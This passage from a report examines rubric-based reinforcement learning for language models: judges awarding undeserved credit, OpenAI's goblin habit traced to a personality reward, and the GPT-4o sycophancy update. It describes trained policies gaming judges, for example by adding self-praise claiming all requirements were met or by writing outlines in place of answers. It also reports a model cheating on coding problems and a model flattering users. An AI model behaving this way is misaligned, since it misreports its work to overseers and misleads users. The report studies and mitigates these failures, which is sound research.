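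| What participants saw | Study 1 (115 people) | Study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving clips only | 31% | not tested |
| Clips of alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Alternative outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Amitai and colleagues describe the single explanations as better than guessing. But guessing would score 50% on their two-option sample question, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the percentages. The combination's advantage appeared in both studies and was largest for an agent that changed lanes and kept to the right, two habits that were hard to tell apart because they tended to occur together.

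People were poor judges of what helped them. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, though they did best with it. In the first study, people who saw only driving clips gave the highest average satisfaction rating and got the fewest answers right, although neither satisfaction nor confidence differed statistically significantly between groups. So an audit team's opinion that a rubric was useful would be weak evidence that it was.

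In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) used similar comparisons to explain rewards that a neural network had learned. They tested the explanations on a second neural network as a stand-in for human readers. It learned to predict rewards for new behaviour, but it remains unclear whether people would learn as much.

### From formulas to rubrics

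The mistake most of the experts made in Hungry-Thirsty should be less common with rubrics for single replies. A judge scores the whole reply once, so a policy can't collect points by standing still, and people can correctly read the rubric as a set of grades. They could make the mistake again when a model works through many steps and earns credit along the way.

A language model can also write sensible answers before rubric training begins, whereas the agents in these games start with no useful behaviour. Forecasters can sample the model's replies before training, score them with the rubric and see which habits get the highest scores. If the algorithm penalises drift from the original model, as GRPO can, those habits are a reasonable first guess at what training will reinforce. No one has yet measured how accurate such forecasts would be.

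In other ways, rubrics make behaviour harder to predict. The practitioners dealt with four or eight numbers, while the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues contain well over 100,000 criteria. There are far more possible replies than routes across 16 squares. A reader of a rubric must also predict how the judge will apply it, and the policy may acquire some traits unrelated to any criterion.

The highway studies suggest giving auditors examples of behaviour along with the criteria. GRPO has no direct equivalent of reward bars because it has no network that predicts future reward. But developers could record each reply's score on each criterion and show auditors pairs of replies with their scores side by side.

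The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient could also be adapted to language models, although *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* does not cover them. The stent rubric gives five points for asking about the location, three for giving a check-up frequency and two for mentioning the guidelines. A doctor might rank a reply that does all three first, followed by one that only gives a frequency, one that only mentions the guidelines and one that only asks about the location. The rubric scores these replies 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. It therefore ranks the doctor's last choice second, which puts two of the six pairs in the wrong order and gives a coefficient of (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The developers could then correct the weights before training anything. But they would find the problem only if the four replies included one that only asks about the location. A ranking of ordinary boat races would have missed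 the lagoon problem in the same way, because none of those races would have included laps of the lagoon.

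## Does the judge pay for what the criterion says?

Even if a doctor corrected the weights in the stent rubric, the policy might still learn the wrong habit, because the judge could give the points for asking about location to a reply that never asks. Judges do make such mistakes, and training reinforces the responses that get higher scores because of them.

### How often judges misapply criteria

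Mahmoud and colleagues measured these mistakes before training anything. They took responses by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, each with its own rubric. Several candidate judges decided which criteria each response met. A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses. All the models received the same grading instructions, so any difference between two verdicts comes from the models.

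The table compares four candidates with the panel's majority vote. "Undeserved credit" is the share of all verdicts in which the judge marked a criterion as met and the panel did not.

| Judge | Medical: agreement | Medical: undeserved credit | Science: agreement | Science: undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
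| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Each panel member agreed with the other two 95% to 97% of the time, so a few of the disagreements probably involve criteria that competent graders read differently.

The cheaper judges mostly err in the policy's favour. On science prompts, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit in 19.8% of verdicts and withheld deserved credit in only 4.4%. The agreement rate understates this problem, because a policy can learn to produce whatever earns undeserved credit. The test responses also came from a model not yet trained against any of these judges. Training favours responses that the judge overrates, so a judge that does well on this test can do worse during training.

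### Credit for missing content

The stent question comes from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026). In the paper's example, the judge marks the location criterion as met for a response that, like Response A, only notes that guidelines differ between regions.

With the hypothetical weights used earlier, the mistake adds five points to Response A's score and reverses the update.

| | Response A | Response B |
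|---|---|---|
| Reward with correct grading | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reward minus the group mean of 0.35 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Reward if the judge credits A with asking for the location | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Reward minus the group mean of 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Training now makes the policy more likely to mention regional guidelines and less likely to ask the question. The rubric has not changed, and a person reading it would expect the opposite.

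Fan and Yoon call this failure *vacuous credit*: the judge gives a criterion a high score although the response completely omits the information or action it requires. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, they calculate how much of the reward is vacuous:

$$v(x,y)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k\in C} w_k\,m_k\,e_k$$

*C* is the set of criteria that require some information or action, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $m_k$ is 1 if the judge gives credit for criterion $k$, and $e_k$ is 1 if the response entirely omits the required content. *P* is the number of points available. For Response A, the result is 5/10, or 0.5. Subtracting this from 0.7 gives the correct reward of 0.2.

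Fan and Yoon ran a deletion test to find out how much judges rely on the required content. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each of 1,000 responses that had been judged correct during training. In one copy, it deleted everything that satisfied a particular criterion but kept the generic statements. In the other, it did the reverse.

| Judge | Awards kept without the required content | Awards kept without generic statements |
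|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, deleting what the criterion asked for lowered the award rate by only 11 percentage points more than deleting filler did. These figures depend on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 deleted that content, since anything left might justify some of the awards. The test also used only responses that had already earned credit, so the figures don't show how often a judge would give credit to an ordinary response that lacked the same content.

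### What training does with the errors

A judge's occasional wrong verdicts might average out over thousands of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training the same Qwen model four times, on medical or science prompts and with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They kept all other training settings the same.

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. The researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

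$$\text{exploitation rate}(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums cover every criterion for every test prompt. *w* is the criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the judge newly credits it at checkpoint *t*, and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose a policy gains credit for criteria worth five, three and two points, and the whole panel rejects only the five-point one. The exploitation rate is then 5/10, or 50%.

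With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

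The starting values need careful interpretation because a policy words its answers differently each time, so some criteria gain credit at a new checkpoint by chance. The rise is better evidence of learning, but it has two possible causes. The policy may be finding more ways to get undeserved credit, or it may be running out of real improvements, which would make errors a larger share of the new credit. Either way, the training reward becomes a worse guide to quality. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 350 and then fell to 0.36, while the judge's own reward kept rising.

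HealthBench, the benchmark with criteria written by physicians, provides a separate check because its grader, GPT-4.1, was neither a training judge nor on the panel. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text gives 25%, but its scores work out to 19%). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. The weak judge's policy still ended well above where it started, so training with many undeserved awards can improve a model for a while.

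Other teams found the same divergence. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Both GPT-4o-mini and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the model's responses on the hardest part of HealthBench. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. Fan and Yoon saw training rewards rise as their panel's scores fell, both with GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

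### How far to trust the panel

All of these comparisons use some language models to check others, and the models may share blind spots. So Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel and both training judges with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria, so a judge that marks every criterion as met scores badly.

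The panel members scored between 79 and 81, which is within the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. The weak judge scored 76 on medical responses and 75 on science responses. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80 on both, so by this measure it was as good as the panel. The panel may therefore sometimes be wrong when it rejects credit that the strong judge gave, and the 15% to 28% of new credit it disputed may overstate that judge's errors.

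The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, because the experts also ranked it lower and its policy's HealthBench score fell. But the experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to prompts with other rubrics, and neither model had trained against these judges. Nobody in this comparison checked the panel on the responses most likely to fool it. Each training run used a single random seed, so the exact percentages could change if the runs were repeated, but the pattern held in both fields and at all three model sizes.

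### Three kinds of misreading

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which a judge gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the judge and the panel, then wrote a sentence about what the judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model sorted the sentences into categories.

Yang and colleagues reproduce a rubric that can illustrate the categories. It comes from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training. The prompt is a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. The responses described here are hypothetical.

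- **Partial satisfaction (36.0% of cases).** The judge gives full credit for part of a criterion. One criterion requires the response to note that the injury becomes much less common after age 5 *and* is very rare after age 7. A response that mentions only age 5 would get credit. Such missing halves account for 32.9% of all cases, and most of the remainder are lists with too few items.
- **Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%).** The judge fills in something the response never states. Another criterion requires an explicit statement that the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4, and a judge might accept a response that only calls it "a toddler injury".
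- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea or just the right topic. A response might discuss how age affects the risk and get credit for an age range that it gets wrong.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. An auditor could therefore look for the same patterns in a new run. The explanations are less certain than the counts because the researchers told GPT-5.4 that the judge had been fooled and asked why, which made it unlikely to blame an ambiguous criterion or a mistaken panel.

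### What a reader could have foreseen

Compound wording is easy to spot. Before training, a reader could flag every criterion that contains "and", "at least three" or "explains why", and the developers could split these into separate items. This would be a sensible precaution because the most common type of error involved a missing half of a compound criterion.

It is harder to say how well such wording predicts errors, because the categories describe only criteria that a judge got wrong. If a third of all criteria in the collection have two parts, about a third of the errors would fall on them even if the wording made no difference. A useful prediction would require separate error rates for two-part and single-part criteria.

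Reading the judge's instructions as well would have made the forecast worse. Under the grading template, the judge should give credit only if the response meets every part of a criterion, so a reader would reasonably expect a response that meets only some parts to get no credit. By the panel's count, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, broke this rule thousands of times.

Some vague wording can lead to errors that a reader could catch. Fan and Yoon contrast a criterion that "considers the patient's location" with one that "asks for the patient's location". A reply that mentions regional differences arguably meets the looser version, so a careful reader might insist on the stricter one. But the amount of undeserved credit depends heavily on the judge. With the same rubrics for medical prompts, the exploitation rate ended at 65% under one judge and never exceeded 21% under the other, and a reader could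 not have told from the criteria which to expect.

### Praise written for the judge

Policies have also earned credit with text that claims success. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. A response earned a reward of 1 if the judge found that it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the policy began adding sentences such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!"

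One prompt asks for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. A policy trained with an untuned judge wrote the invitation, then added a tally of its exclamation points and rewrote the whole text several times, labelling one version as final. Another prompt asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class, and a policy followed each joke with a note in brackets about the requirements the joke satisfied. A teacher would have to delete these notes before using the jokes.

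He and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common the habit is. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives counts for several policies on 541 instruction-following prompts. The starting model ended 10 responses with a summary or self-assessment. After training with a reward called Rubric-ARM, it ended 133 that way, and 56 of these endings claimed that the response had followed the instructions.

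The additions hurt the Rubric-ARM policy's accuracy. It failed 63% of the constraints on capitalisation, and its accuracy rose 12 percentage points under a looser check that also tests each response without its first line, its last line or its bold and italic formatting. The habit was less common in other policies. Those trained with the paper's own method ended only 15 to 23 responses this way, and one trained with another rubric reward ended 17.

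Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, show that the results of rubric training can depend heavily on what a model learned beforehand. They trained small Qwen models on science questions with the same rubrics and judge, Qwen3-32B, but prepared them in two ways. Some models first imitated complete answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. The others wrote their own answers and learned, word by word, which continuations the larger model gave high probability when it could see the rubric.

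After 600 steps of rubric training, a keyword search for mentions of the rubric or claims about the response's own quality flagged 75.2% of responses from the policy that had imitated complete answers, and 1.7% of the other policy's. One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The first policy's response described a derivation without giving it, and claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric criteria. The judge gave it a perfect score, and gave 0.648 to the other policy's response, which contained actual formulas.

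The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, this time requiring it to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims of correctness alone. The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The other policy's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889, but the judge regraded so few of its responses that the comparison is weak.

In another run, when the larger model was instead asked for a complete answer, with no mention of maximising the score, the policy that imitated it learned a different trick and began writing outlines instead of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote directions such as "Provide a quantitative example" but gave no example, and the judge awarded the response 30 points out of 30.

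These results show a problem with predicting a policy from its reward. An auditor could have read every rubric, and even known that this judge rewards responses for merely claiming to comply, and still not been able to tell which of the two policies would exploit that weakness. The auditor would also have needed to know how the developers had prepared the model.

### Better judges and clearer prohibitions

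A stronger judge is the most direct remedy, and the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it prevents most of the undeserved credit. But the judge has to grade every response in training, and Yang and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Better grading also doesn't address faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

Developers can instead train a cheaper judge. He et al. fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with human graders from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini (0.723). After reading the responses, the researchers reported that policies trained with the tuned judge were less prone to self-praise.

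They also added two criteria to every rubric. One is that the response is free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other is that its last sentence is complete. He and colleagues report that this solved the problem in their experiments, again without giving a rate. Readable criteria made this fault easy to correct, since one plain sentence was enough to penalise it. But the researchers found it by reading the policy's responses, because nothing in the original criteria indicated it.

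### Dropping criteria at random

At each training step, *Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of a rubric's criteria, often 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. The judge and the wording of the criteria stay the same. The method removes the same criteria for all responses to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable.

On average, dropping criteria doesn't change which responses come out ahead before the algorithm standardises their scores. It does add noise, most of all for a response whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. A response that is better in many respects usually keeps its lead whichever criteria are dropped. Yang and colleagues think this makes shortcuts harder to learn, but they present the explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

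The table shows results for their 8-billion-parameter model late in training, averaged over steps 400 to 600. "Overclaimed" criteria are those that GPT-4o-mini credits and Claude rejects.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: Claude's score | Medical: overclaimed | Science: Claude's score | Science: overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
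| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout helped most on science prompts, but the training judge still overclaimed on roughly 30% of criteria there. On medical prompts, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

The medical gains may be no larger than the normal variation between runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of their dropout settings, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical prompts with half the criteria dropped. Claude scored the two runs at 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The larger model's seven-point science gain is well outside that range, but it comes from a single run.

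Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so removing one criterion may leave a near-copy that rewards the same shortcut. The nursemaid's elbow rubric has three criteria about the upper age limit. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and removed each group as a whole. In their main comparison, this raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the field and model size.

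### Requiring evidence for credit

MetaRubric is designed to prevent vacuous credit directly. Its judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. The judge might still give Response A a high first score on the location criterion, but if the second score is 0 because the response contains no question about location, the response earns none of the five points.

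The method also pairs each training prompt with a twin that differs in one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, and has its own rubric. To test whether the policy's response contains specific facts, a small separate model tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only that response. Between stages of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy keeps failing and rewrites ambiguous criteria. It accepts a rewrite only if the judge then agrees more closely with reference verdicts on other responses and a separate review finds the requirement unchanged.

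Fan and Yoon tested MetaRubric on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, which can be marked without a judge. It raised accuracy by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO on three models. But other variants of GRPO, which have none of these checks, came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric, so most of the improvement doesn't require the checks.

A more specific test removed the evidence checks and kept the rest of the method. This lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench conversations from 13.02 to 11.80. Each configuration was run only once, so a difference this small may not be reliable. Benchmark scores don't directly measure how much vacuous credit remained.

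The rewriting creates a new difficulty for auditors, because one who received only the final rubric would be reading some criteria that had not applied for much of the training. The system revised 45.2% of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria, and the average criterion grew from 41 words to 46. The new wording is usually more explicit, so it should be easier to apply correctly. But the model had learned from a series of changing rubrics and weights. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh copy on the final rubric alone, it scored 9.04, compared with 8.83 before any training and 13.02 with the full method.

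## How did OpenAI trace ChatGPT's goblin habit to a reward?

In the experiments above, researchers knew from the start which reward they were testing. OpenAI, however, first noticed that ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors, and connected the habit to a reward only months later, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

OpenAI had designed this reward to encourage "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Choosing it added a system prompt before the user's message, with instructions to be a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The excerpt that OpenAI published mentions truth, science and critical thinking, but no creatures. This excerpt is the closest thing outsiders have to a written criterion, although OpenAI does not say whether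 the reward used this text.

### The first warning

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), called the model "warmer" and said that AI should be enjoyable to talk to. Users then complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be counted too. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common.

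OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It has not published the underlying rates, and a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

Someone reading the stated aims might have thought to check for overfamiliarity, since a developer that wants a warm model can easily get one that is too warm, but would have had no reason to count mentions of goblins. OpenAI counted them because one employee had happened to see some.

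### Narrowing it down to one personality

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" came up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI then looked at which users were getting these responses. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. So, on average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response without that setting.

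According to OpenAI figures reported in PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional.

OpenAI reasonably argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly, but the uneven spread doesn't show that a reward was responsible. A model instructed to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness might mention goblins more often without being rewarded for it. The habit's growth from one model to the next was better evidence, because it suggested that something in training was strengthening it.

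OpenAI was already looking at the Nerdy personality because of the traffic count. The stated aim then became useful because goblin metaphors are a kind of playful language, which made the training for that personality a sensible place to look.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. For example, if the task is to explain why a program crashes, one response might mention "a little goblin in the loop" while another just names the faulty line. A reward that regularly scored the goblin version higher would explain the habit. Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that creatures just appear more often in tasks where scores are high.

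OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. The one for the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it tended to score versions of a response that mentioned creatures higher than versions that didn't.

If the words made no difference to the scores, the figure should be around 50%. The strength of the evidence from 76.2% depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not give. If it was 16 out of 21 datasets, for example, chance alone would produce a result at least that high about once in 75 tries, assuming the datasets were independent. OpenAI also does not say how much higher the scores were.

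The comparison also doesn't prove that the reward favoured the words themselves. Responses with goblins may have contained more jokes, and the jokes may have earned the high scores. Goblins would have become more common either way, because training reinforces whatever tends to accompany high scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls this effect trait hitchhiking. A more direct test would replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, leave the rest of the response unchanged and score it again, much as Fan and Yoon did when they deleted the content that a criterion required. OpenAI reports no such test, but it concludes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures".

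Codex could make this comparison without anyone knowing what the reward was for. It needed the responses and a separate score from each reward signal, and the signals could have been numbered instead of named. If OpenAI had kept only the total score, the other signals might have hidden the pattern. The reward's stated aim helped explain the result afterwards, since a reward for a playful personality could plausibly favour goblins.

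### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without that prompt. A reader who knew where the reward applied would probably have expected any side effects to appear only under the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, a tenfold increase with the prompt would be matched by an almost tenfold increase without it, though the words could still be much rarer there. OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. But something else in training could have raised both rates, and OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the Nerdy reward to find out.

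The habit spread unevenly in the released models, since it declined under the Efficient and Professional personalities. Perhaps the prompts for these more businesslike personalities held back a habit the model had otherwise picked up.

The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text. OpenAI uses some of the responses from reinforcement learning as examples for this training. Once the Nerdy reward had made goblins more common, some responses that mentioned them became examples, which strengthened the habit. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

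### A test with smaller models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) based a controlled experiment on the goblin case. They fine-tuned small open models on responses that mentioned goblins, each time under a single system prompt, and then tested the models under other prompts.

The training prompt strongly affected how far the habit spread. After Qwen3-4B learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. When the researchers instead trained it under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit mostly stayed with that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context. Training under a prompt close to that default would therefore change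 behaviour more widely than training under an unusual persona.

This makes the spread in ChatGPT more puzzling, but the researchers also found that earlier training affects how far the habit spreads. When they trained the habit under three specific prompts and averaged the results, goblins appeared in 0.4% of responses under other prompts. When they first trained the habit with no system prompt, goblins appeared in 46.4% of responses under those other prompts. Further training under the specific prompts then raised the rate to 68.0%, even though that training had almost no effect under other prompts when done alone.

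Something similar may have happened at OpenAI if creature words in the general fine-tuning data made the habit part of the model's normal behaviour. But these experiments trained models by imitation, whereas the Nerdy reward acted through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues ran one experiment with reinforcement learning, in which the habit was cheating on coding problems. After training under a prompt for an expert programmer, the model cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and 53.6% under one that told it not to cheat. So a habit learned through reinforcement learning can also spread to other prompts, even when no responses are reused as training examples.

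### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. An auditor who checked only which personalities GPT-5.5 offered would have thought the problem was gone.

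Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI responded by instructing the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction was in Codex's public files, twice according to Gizmodo. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The public could not learn from the instruction why the model had the habit OpenAI wanted to stop.

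Outsiders also had trouble reproducing the habit. The tester in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tried for about an hour to get GPT models to mention goblins in simple one-question chats, with and without the Codex instructions, and failed. OpenAI could count how often the words appeared across an enormous number of real conversations, but an outside auditor running a short test could easily have missed the habit.

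OpenAI does not say in its account whether a later model lost the habit. Even if one did, it would be hard to tell how much each fix contributed, since OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data.

### What OpenAI did not publish

The most important omission is that OpenAI doesn't describe the form of the Nerdy reward or quote its text. OpenAI calls it a "reward signal", but it may have been a judge with a rubric, a reward model or something else.

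If the reward came from a reward model, the case shows only how OpenAI investigated an opaque reward. If it came from a judge with a rubric, the judge may have scored creature metaphors too highly, like the judges in the previous section that misapplied their criteria. Or it may have applied its rubric correctly, since a goblin metaphor is playful language, and OpenAI writes that one "little goblin" could be charming. The problem was repetition across many conversations, which a judge can't detect when it scores one response at a time.

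The case shows that a developer can fail to foresee a habit that a reward encourages, even when the developer knows what the reward is for and has full access to its own training data. It does not prove that a readable criterion failed.

### The GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had released a model with a more serious fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

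OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had changed several things at once. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Others involved fresher data and the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

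This could happen even if neither reward were faulty. Suppose flattery lowers a response's score by 0.3 points under the primary reward and raises it by 0.2 points under users' ratings. With equal weights, flattery lowers the total by 0.1. If the developer doubles the weight on ratings, flattery raises the total by 0.1, and training now encourages it. Someone who could read descriptions of both rewards but not their weights couldn't tell whether flattery raised or lowered the total. OpenAI has not published the weights or said what the primary reward was.

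Sycophancy was easier to foresee than the goblins. People often like agreement, so rewarding a thumbs-up might well encourage flattery. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and employees had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company had not told its expert testers to look for it.

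The tests OpenAI did run mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence the new reward used, so flattery that raised the reward could also have improved the trial's results. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

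By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and hold back a model based on testers' impressions, even when the trial with users goes well.

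## What if the criteria are applied correctly but leave things out?

The GPT-4o update did well in most of OpenAI's tests even though it was a worse model, partly because none of the tests covered sycophancy. A rubric can have a similar gap. If a reply to the stent patient asks where they live, gives a check-up frequency, and notes that guidelines vary by region, it earns all ten points even if it also makes three false statements about blood thinners. A more careful judge wouldn't help, because none of the criteria concerns false statements.

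### The same judges, with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical model they had trained with the strong judge, which gave relatively little undeserved credit. On 500 prompts, they compared the trained model's responses with those of the base model it started from, before rubric training. Their panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when rating the responses without them.

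Without the rubrics, the judges rated each response from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Completeness improved and overall quality declined in all three judges' ratings. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one more than halved the decline in overall quality in both medicine and science. The science policy trained with the strong judge came closest to matching its base model, but it still won only 37.6% of comparisons.

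These judges still had some criteria, in effect one general rubric instead of 500 specific ones. Their instructions listed the five qualities and included directions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate response.

The judge's instructions can greatly affect the results. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) judged several policies with these instructions and again with a prompt that Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had used in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. The second prompt lists depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider. One policy beat the base model in 20.7% of comparisons under the first prompt and 88.6% under the second. Ryu and colleagues did not report the second test for ordinary rubric training, so the 78.4% preference for the base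 model might shrink or even reverse under other instructions. But the average medical response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and that measurement doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

### What the rubrics reward

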